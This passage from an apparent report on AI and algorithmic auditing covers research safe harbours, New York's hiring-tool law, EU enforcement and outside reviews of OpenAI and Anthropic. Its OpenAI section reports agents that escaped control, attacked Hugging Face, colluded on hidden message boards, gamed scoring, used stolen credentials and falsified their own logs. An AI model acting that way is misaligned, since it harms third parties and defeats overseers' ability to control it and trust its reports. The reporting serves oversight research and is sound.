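Outside researchers like Buolamwini and Gebru can publish what they like, but they risk losing access or facing legal threats. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes companies using anti-hacking laws and civil suits to stop outsiders from gathering data.

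American law gives researchers partial protection. In a case whose plaintiffs included Wilson and his colleague Alan Mislove, a federal court ruled in 2020 that merely breaking a website's terms of service was not a crime under the main anti-hacking law. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But companies can still sue for breach of contract, and research on bias does not clearly count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on the trustworthiness of AI from the ban on bypassing digital locks.

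Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed rules for disclosing faults (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for the same work (a technical safe harbour). The technical promise matters because testing a model's safeguards often involves sending requests that the developer's terms forbid. It is also harder to keep, because a criminal could pose as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants.

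In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still urging governments and developers to adopt targeted safe harbours that would protect only auditors and researchers who follow established good practice. Careless ones would remain liable for any harm they caused. These conditions need care, because a developer that could decide for itself who had acted in good faith could withdraw protection from any researcher whose findings it disliked.

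## Enforcement: what happens after a finding, in New York City and the European Union

An auditor may be free to publish an unfavorable finding, but the audited company may also be free to ignore it. What happens next depends on enforcement, which can mean three separate things. The first is a duty to be audited, which requires a company to hire an auditor or face a penalty. The second is a duty to act on findings, which requires the company to fix what the auditor found or at least explain why it won't. The third is penalties for auditors that miss or hide a problem that a competent and honest auditor would have reported.

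A law can contain the first without the other two. Imagine a city that makes every restaurant hire a hygiene inspector once a year and post the result, but lets restaurants with rats stay open and never checks the inspectors. A restaurant could obey that law perfectly and still poison its customers. Three real laws differ in much the same way:

| | New York City, hiring tools | EU, large online platforms | EU, medical devices |
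|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to be audited | Yearly, if the tool falls under the law | Yearly | For riskier devices, before sale and regularly afterwards |
| Duty to act on findings | None | Follow each recommendation or explain why not | No sales without a valid certificate |
| Penalties for auditors | None in the law | Fines for misleading the regulator, but not for a poor audit | Loss of official status, and damages in some national courts |

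### What New York's law asks of employers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law took effect in July 2023, after two delays.

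A first violation costs up to $500, and each later one costs $500 to $1,500. Each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used one unaudited tool all year would therefore owe at most about $550,000, plus penalties for any candidates it had failed to notify.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two, but it sets no minimum ratio. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes an invented example of an audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". White applicants have a ratio of 0.58 and Asian women 0.33. These groups are tiny, so chance could explain some of the gap. But even an employer with thousands of applicants could publish those ratios and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law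 144, though it would still risk a lawsuit under anti-discrimination laws.

The law relies on publicity instead. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes the idea that applicants would read the results and decide whether to be assessed by the tool. But the city's rules don't require employers to offer any other way to apply, and few people who need a job will decide not to apply because of the published ratios.

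### Refusing to comply, or deciding that the law doesn't apply

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024). Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may also still be looking for an auditor, have posted the audit where nobody can find it, or have paid for an audit and hidden the result. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell which has happened, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

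The extent of noncompliance therefore depends on how many of the 267 employers used a tool covered by the law, which nobody knows. If one in ten did, about 27 had a duty to publish and, judging by the 14 audits, roughly half of them met it. If half did, about 134 had the duty and only one in ten met it.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the definition. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's rules define this narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and two interviewers 30% each needs an audit. If it instead gave the score 30% and the interviewers 35% each, it wouldn't need one, as long as it never let the score overrule them. The employer decides for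 itself whether its tool is covered, and applicants can't see the weights.

Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Another employer had posted an audit under a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered. According to Groves, lobbying by large employers and software vendors helped narrow the definition while the city was writing its rules.

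Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then refused to publish the audits. Some clients were waiting to see whether the city would penalise anybody. An employer that keeps using such a tool in the city without publishing the audit is breaking the law.

Groves could find only around 20 employers with published audits by March 2024, in a city with about 200,000 employers. The total doesn't distinguish employers that refused from those that judged themselves exempt or had no such tool, so it is better evidence of how little information the law produced than of how many employers broke it.

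Refusal and discretion need different remedies. More inspections and larger fines would deter an employer that knows it is breaking the law, but not one that has lawfully given the score 30% of the weight. To reach the second employer, the city would have to widen the definition, or make employers register their hiring tools and justify any claim that a tool is exempt. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* singled out the law's narrow scope as a fault.

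### Why an employer might hide a bad result

An employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Suppose an audit finds a ratio of 0.60, and that an employer who hides it has a 2% chance of being caught and fined $550,000, an expected cost of $11,000. Suppose also that publishing it raises the chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case by two percentage points, an expected cost of $40,000. Hiding the audit breaks the law but saves the employer an expected $29,000. The chance of detection would have to exceed about 7% before publishing became cheaper. The employer could avoid both costs by repairing or dropping the tool, but Local Law 144 doesn't require either.

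The published results are what we would expect if employers hid bad audits. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.80. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. Employers with good tools may also have been more willing to hire an auditor, which could also explain the results.

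A regulator who wanted to act on the published audits would also struggle to interpret them. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for them, because the city keeps no central register. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and these included only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers or auditors had posted each new report at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results.

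Many applicants don't state their sex or race. Auditors must report how many people they couldn't classify, but they leave those people out of the ratios. For example, a tool might select 90 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men, a ratio of 0.90, while another 100 applicants left the question about sex blank. If all 100 were women and the tool selected ten of them, the true ratio would be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.80. One auditor told Groves about a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split.

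The law did change some employers' conduct. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Groves credits the law with creating a standard test and prompting some companies to adopt wider safeguards. But dropping a tool helps applicants only if the recruiters who replace it are less biased, and no law requires employers to publish audits of their recruiters.

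### How the city looked for violations

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints. In the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner told the city council that the department had received few complaints, was not expert in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources for this work from the administration that passed the law. She said it planned to continue with an "education-first approach".

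The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply. People who lose a job opportunity rarely learn whether a tool rejected them, let alone how much weight the employer gave its score. Those who do suspect a violation must then reach the right office. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, made test calls to the city's helpline for a review published in December 2025. According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, 75% of those calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that sells help with AI audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer.

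The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Because all 32 companies came from researchers' lists of published audits, the review could not have identified employers that had published no audit.

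Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The law's text supports the Comptroller's reading, because it lets the city's lawyers bring proceedings to correct violations without requiring a complaint first.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and to review audits more closely. But it saw no evidence of widespread violations and said its resources were limited. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified.

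The department's approach may now be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to companies, says the department has a more aggressive commissioner, Samuel Levine, more money and staff, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine has also stressed using existing laws to regulate AI. A more active department should catch more employers that refuse to comply. But unless it also changes the definition, an employer could still lawfully avoid an audit by adjusting the weights.

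### Europe's duty to answer the auditor

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves companies less room to exempt themselves. Article 37 requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission decides which services meet that threshold, and a company that disagrees has to challenge the decision in court.

Each platform still chooses and pays its own auditor. The Act bans fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with one platform. For a year before and after the audit, the auditor may not sell the platform other services related to what it audits. In the first round, Ernst & Young audited Meta's and Google's services, FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm, audited Wikipedia.

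Auditors check, among other things, the platform's own assessment of the risks it creates. Terzis and colleagues explain that this assessment covers the spread of illegal content and effects on fundamental rights, democratic processes and matters such as public health. The law lets platforms choose their own methods. An auditor therefore has to judge, for instance, whether a platform has properly assessed its effect on an election, although there is no agreed way to measure that effect.

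For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Several reports in the first round, published in late 2024, were negative overall, including the one on X, so auditors were willing to report some failures even though the platforms had hired and paid them. But a platform that fails one obligation out of 50 gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 30, so readers have to read the separate conclusions to learn how serious the problems are. As Brown of BABL AI observed, most of the early checks concerned procedures, so a platform could turn many negative conclusions positive by improving its documents.

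When an opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt a report on its response. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any other steps it has taken. It must publish its report and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit.

The Act requires a platform to answer the auditor's recommendations, but not to follow them. Suppose an auditor recommends that a platform measure how its recommendation algorithm affects teenagers' sleep, and the platform replies that its existing surveys are good enough. Researchers could criticise that reply in public, and the Commission could reject it and open a case. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its yearly worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, that is up to €6 billion, about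 10,000 times the yearly maximum for one unaudited hiring tool in New York.

The Commission's first cases did not depend on the audits. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta by the end of April 2024, months before the first audit reports appeared. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts were verified, that its archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. Outsiders could notice all of these faults without an auditor's access. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether audits can reveal faults hidden inside a company, which is the main thing they could add.

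Outside researchers might also find hidden faults. Terzis and colleagues note that the Act lets approved researchers request a platform's internal data to study the risks the platform creates. If the researchers' results contradicted an auditor's positive conclusion, the Commission would have a reason to examine both the platform and the audit.

The third round of reports from the first platforms to come under the Act was due in late November 2026. Three rounds are enough to check whether auditors keep repeating the same recommendations. If they do, the duty to answer them has not been enough to make platforms act. If negative conclusions have turned positive, the platform may have changed its service or only its paperwork, and a reader would still need to check which.

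### When the auditor misses a fraud

Neither law penalises an auditor for doing a poor audit. New York City's law places duties, and therefore penalties, on employers. The European Commission can fine an auditor for giving misleading answers to its questions, but not for carelessly overlooking a fault.

European courts have had to decide what a careless auditor owes to the people who relied on it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone. By the time French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received its implants. To sell the implants in the EU, PIP needed approval from a "notified body", a private organisation that a government authorises to check makers of medical devices. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which examined its quality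 system and visited its factory, but announced the visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland has argued that PIP deceived it too.

A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But a notified body that has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements must take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations. The court left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages.

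This standard doesn't require auditors to check everything, which would be impossible. Its weakness is that an auditor who looks at very little will come across few warning signs, and so will seldom have to look further.

The patient lost her case in Germany later that year, although the same German court accepted in 2020 that patients could in principle sue a certifier. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that judgment in 2015, and the country's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Part of the case against it was that PIP had bought far too little approved silicone to fill the implants it sold, which an auditor could have discovered by comparing purchases with sales.

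In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to make provisional payments of €3,000 to each of 20,000 women, €60 million in all. A risk of that size gives an auditor good reason to check the invoices. But the judgments came years after the harm, and a small AI evaluator, which could not pay such a sum, might respond by narrowing the scope of its audits or refusing the most dangerous clients, who most need an audit. Damages would also be harder to win from the auditor of a hiring tool, because a rejected applicant, unlike a woman with a faulty implant, may never learn that the product was involved.

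A narrower rule could make auditors liable for skipping a test they had agreed to do or ignoring a warning, but not for every fault they missed. Lawmakers can also require better audits in advance. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation obliges notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years, even if they suspect nothing.

### Why more inspections achieved little in Gujarat

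Regulators could also inspect more often themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this with 960 industrial plants in Gujarat, the Indian state where they had also tested a new system of audits. They chose half of the plants at random for extra inspections, more than doubling the visits those plants received. Inspectors cited more of them for breaking pollution limits. Yet the regulator was no more likely to impose costly penalties on them, compliance rose only slightly, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

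One reason was that the extra inspections went to plants chosen at random, and so mostly found moderate violations. The regulator normally concentrated on plants it suspected of being very dirty. It inspected half of all plants less than once a year, but might visit the worst suspects ten times. As in the audit experiment, it kept its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, so most of the plants that received extra visits faced little added risk of severe punishment. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the regulator's own targeted inspections cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate comes from a model of how the regulator and the plants behave, so it is less certain than the experiment's results.

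The regulator also had poor information about which plants were dirtiest. This may help explain why more honest audits reduced pollution in the same state while extra inspections barely did. The audits measured pollution at every plant in the scheme, so they could reveal extreme polluters that the regulator had not suspected.

Random checks on employers in New York would probably run into a similar problem. Many would find no tool that the law covers, and others would find a missing web page. Even a very low impact ratio would not violate Local Law 144. The Comptroller's review identified better leads, such as federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission that name users or vendors of hiring tools. Some random checks would still be worthwhile, because a department that follows only leads can't learn what it is missing. It could, for example, choose one employer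 in ten at random and the rest from leads.

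## Outside reviews of frontier AI developers in 2026

Outsiders who examined frontier AI developers in 2026 needed an invitation, unlike a city inspector looking into an employer, and the developers had a large say in what they could see and publish. The fullest public records come from METR, which investigated an incident at OpenAI in August and reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risks of its own models in October and November. Between these two projects, six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to external auditors.

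| | OpenAI incident, August | Anthropic, October | Anthropic, November | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | OpenAI chose the investigators; no fee, but free use of its models | Anthropic engaged METR, which takes no fees from AI companies | Same reviewer, working closely with the company | Each company hires its own auditor; "independent" has no definition |
| Access | Over 1,000 transcripts and talks with nine researchers; no queries to the main model | One internal document | Extensive private data | No terms set |
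| Publication rights | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, and METR could say so | Reports go to a committee of the company's board |
| Enforcement | None from outside | None from outside | None from outside | The board committee sees that problems are fixed |

None of the four reviews lets an outsider make the company act on a bad finding. They differ more in access and publication, and the review with the widest access also had the most evidence redacted.

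### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI invited three outsiders to study how the models had behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, who joined them on contract, works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms they worked under in unusual detail.

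The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no fee, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence. OpenAI gave them transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. The investigators could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

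The investigators also couldn't query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable response to a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant the investigators could study only what the model had done and couldn't test what it would do in slightly different circumstances.

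The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the misbehaviour. One day earlier, METR had published its own list of questions for such investigations. Six of the seven closely matched questions on that list, and OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement left out three topics that were on METR's list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

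It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The outsiders therefore examined the agents' conduct much more than OpenAI's. OpenAI also set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

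The excluded questions may matter most to a customer. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) lists three earlier chances to notice the activity. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, another team found related activity on 27 June, and an outage set off a security incident on 5 July, six days before the attack. A hospital deciding whether to trust OpenAI would want to know why none of this stopped the agents, but no outsider had permission to find out.

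Within those limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat the automated scoring. They also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small and obvious tests. This matters to future auditors because logs are good evidence only if the system under audit can't alter them.

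For the investigators' first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their draft reports, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, found by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. To check that this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

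A check like this takes little effort, and with it the auditor does not have to rely on the company's word that it has handed over everything. The fuller data also changed the findings. According to Jackson and Ford, Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" during the last visit. If OpenAI had not invited the investigators back, they would have had to publish the earlier, weaker version or nothing.

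### What the investigators could not vouch for

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. This is a nearly pure case of the shared-substrate problem that Ghanem and Al-Bander described. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it summarised an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the agent was being malicious and deceptive. They saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

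They checked samples by hand and caught several errors, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data. They expect that more errors remain. Three people could not have covered the material in six days without AI help, so the realistic alternatives were more time, more people or a model from another company.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report to the company, and they paraphrased some of the rest. They also state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers can't verify that statement, but it is much more useful than no statement, because the investigators would be risking their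 reputations if it were false.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They admit they were conscious that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but tone and emphasis also affect what readers take away, especially those who read only the summary.

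OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* fairly describes the outside reviewers' work as an assessment of how the models behaved. HireVue had overstated ORCAA's audit by presenting it as a verdict on all its products, but OpenAI did not present the reviewers' work as a verdict on its security. The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's account before publication, and checking it was outside their scope. Because the two reports came out on the same day, however, readers might assume that the reviewers had confirmed OpenAI's account.

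Jackson and Ford praise OpenAI for inviting respected researchers, but object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw." It also decides what to do about the findings. Cotra, one of the investigators, agreed with the general point, writing that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to voluntarily bring in outsiders or share data.

Other critics would prefer something like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash. The board lets manufacturers and airlines help gather the facts, since they know their aircraft best, but it keeps them out of the analysis and writes the report itself. An AI investigator with similar powers could still rely on OpenAI's engineers to explain the data, but it would choose its own questions and dates and could stay longer than six days.

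### The October review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's next published review of a developer's safety claims had a much narrower basis. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developer didn't intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". They interviewed nobody and ran no tests for it, so in effect they judged how good Anthropic's argument was.

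The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training methods. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

That last doubt is about whether the assessment is informative. If the methods would also rate most dangerous models as low-risk, a low rating gives little more assurance than a pass from the weak audit described at the start. Readers should then draw most of their reassurance from the other argument, that the models can't yet do enough damage.

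But an argument based on models' limited ability stops holding as models improve. If Anthropic's safeguards had been the main reason for METR's agreement, the conclusion might have carried over to a stronger model with the same safeguards. As it is, each new model needs a fresh assessment. The review covered models as of July and appeared on 20 October, after METR had published a pre-release evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

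The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since a description of how a monitor fails can help someone evade it. But someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, and could not have discovered the error without a reviewer who had seen both versions.

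This is a strong argument for outside review, even when the reviewer sees only a document. METR could correct the impression left by the missing examples without publishing them, because it was free to report which conclusion they supported.

That freedom was formally weak, because Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review and to redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, but they report that it made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed during its review. Readers benefited from Anthropic's restraint, but another company, or Anthropic at a worse time, could have used the same contract to stop publication.

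### More access, more redaction

Jurkovic and colleagues worked under older terms than those Anthropic announced on 15 October, five days before their review appeared. Under the new terms, six METR staff would have nearly the same access to Anthropic's tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic would have no veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to Kanehiro Akinai (2026), editor of the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

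METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on this kind of deeper access. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because rapid automated progress could outrun a company's safety work. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it.

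Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

On paper, the November terms were better for METR than the October ones, which would have let Anthropic block the review altogether. Yet readers could see the full text of the October review, while readers of the November assessment could not see most of the best evidence. A likely explanation is that deeper access brings an auditor closer to commercial secrets, so the company has more to remove. If a company removes little from a shallow review, that is therefore a poor guide to how much it will let an auditor publish after a deep one.

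The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. When evidence is ambiguous, a friendly reviewer is most likely to lean towards the company without noticing, and outside readers would most want to form their own view. A second reviewer with different ties could read the full version and report whether they would have reached the same conclusion, without revealing secrets to Anthropic's rivals.

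METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out the same day and contained a sharper disagreement. METR agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a finding can have greater consequences for a developer than a complaint about its reasoning, because safety policies often tie extra duties to these thresholds. But METR had no power to decide whether the threshold had been crossed, and Anthropic could easily dispute a finding that was only "plausible".

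### Does criticism show that a reviewer is independent?

METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation but still called the company's argument far from adequate. In May, it had reviewed an earlier version of the section on automated research and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). These two criticisms within six months are some evidence against capture, since a thoroughly captured reviewer would have little reason to embarrass the company repeatedly.

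How strongly this criticism suggests that a reviewer is independent depends on how likely a captured reviewer would be to publish it too. If an independent reviewer would publish criticism this strong 80% of the time and a captured one 40%, a reader who began with even odds should put the chance that the reviewer is independent at 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.40), or two in three. If a captured reviewer would be just as willing to criticise a company's methods, provided that the review's overall conclusion stayed favourable, the criticism is no evidence of independence.

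The October and November reviews both fit that less comforting pattern to some extent. METR found serious weaknesses in each case, then agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the October review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low." Such a result helps a company's reputation by showing that it tolerates criticism, and gives it no reason to delay a release.

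The conclusion may still be right. METR may have agreed because the models were too limited to cause a catastrophe, in which case an independent reviewer would have agreed too. But a slightly biased judgement would look the same as an honest one here. The best test would be a case where the evidence supported a conclusion that would cost the developer a lot of money, and neither the October nor the November review reached such a conclusion.

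The veto also weakens the evidence because outsiders see only the reviews a company has allowed. The October review is therefore at least as much evidence of Anthropic's tolerance for criticism as of METR's willingness to criticize. A developer that allowed only mild criticism could accumulate a record of critical reviews that looked just as impressive to outsiders.

METR's finances offer some reassurance, since it announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That could pay for a lot of model use if a developer withdrew its free tokens, but it can't buy a place inside a developer's offices. The pressure that Wijk and colleagues described in August came from their need for developers' future cooperation, and a larger budget does little to relieve it.

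Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board and whose members have no financial stake in the company, could also commission a review independently of its managers. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust may request an external review of the risk report but had not done so. Such a review would still take place inside Anthropic, but the reviewer would have less need to please the people whose work it was judging.

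The evidence that METR's criticism had some effect is stronger than the evidence that it was fully independent. After the May review, METR published an updated version and expected Anthropic to revise its public report along the lines it described. That counts as a consequence, though so far only a change to a document. Evidence that the review changed practice would be a safeguard that Anthropic added, or a release it delayed, because of what METR wrote.

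### What the White House accord leaves open

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI. It is two pages long, and one of them holds the signatures. The companies are Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

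| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and stop them from hacking other systems |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls are working |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all of the above and see that the company fixes problems |

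The design resembles how banks organise risk management, and parts of it are good. The external auditor has to judge whether the controls work, which is harder than confirming that they exist. The auditor also reports to board members as well as to the managers who run the controls. After Enron, American law made a company's audit committee responsible for hiring and overseeing its financial auditor for much the same reason, though the accord doesn't go that far.

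In December the companies added dates. According to Stan, each must form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to hold" the board committee's first meeting by the same day.

This order is awkward because the auditor may start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. An experienced auditor could usefully spend that month telling the company that its draft standards were too weak, but it would then be auditing rules it had helped to write, which is the conflict Desai warns about. If it stays out of the drafting, it will have to accept whatever standards the company chooses, at least at first. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could make audits easier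 to compare but would leave the industry in control of the criteria.

The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, so a company could keep its promise by appointing a firm that has never tested an AI model, or one that earns ten times as much from selling the company consulting as from auditing it. A hospital or an insurer can therefore conclude almost nothing from a company's hiring of an auditor unless it knows who the auditor is and the terms of the engagement.

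Without a deadline, an audit could drag on until customers no longer used the systems it described. A short deadline would also cause problems, since the investigators at OpenAI needed three visits just to get the right data. A sensible schedule might require a first report within six months and updates after major releases.

Publication is the largest gap. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and Mascellino mentions no duty to show them to anyone else. An audit that only the company's directors can read isn't a third-party audit, because no outsider can rely on it. The public would learn that an auditor existed but not what it found, which is close to ideal for a company that wants legitimacy and fears exposure.

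If the auditor finds a serious fault, the committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. Directors can replace a chief executive, so this could be a powerful remedy if the board is willing to use it. But the accord sets no deadline for repairs and doesn't require a company to hold back a dangerous model in the meantime. The directors also owe duties to the company, and some may have approved the product the auditor is criticising.

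The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Under existing law, the Federal Trade Commission can apply indirect pressure by treating a broken public promise as deceptive conduct. But it would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them, which is difficult when the promise is so loose that almost any audit would satisfy it.

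### State laws and the European code

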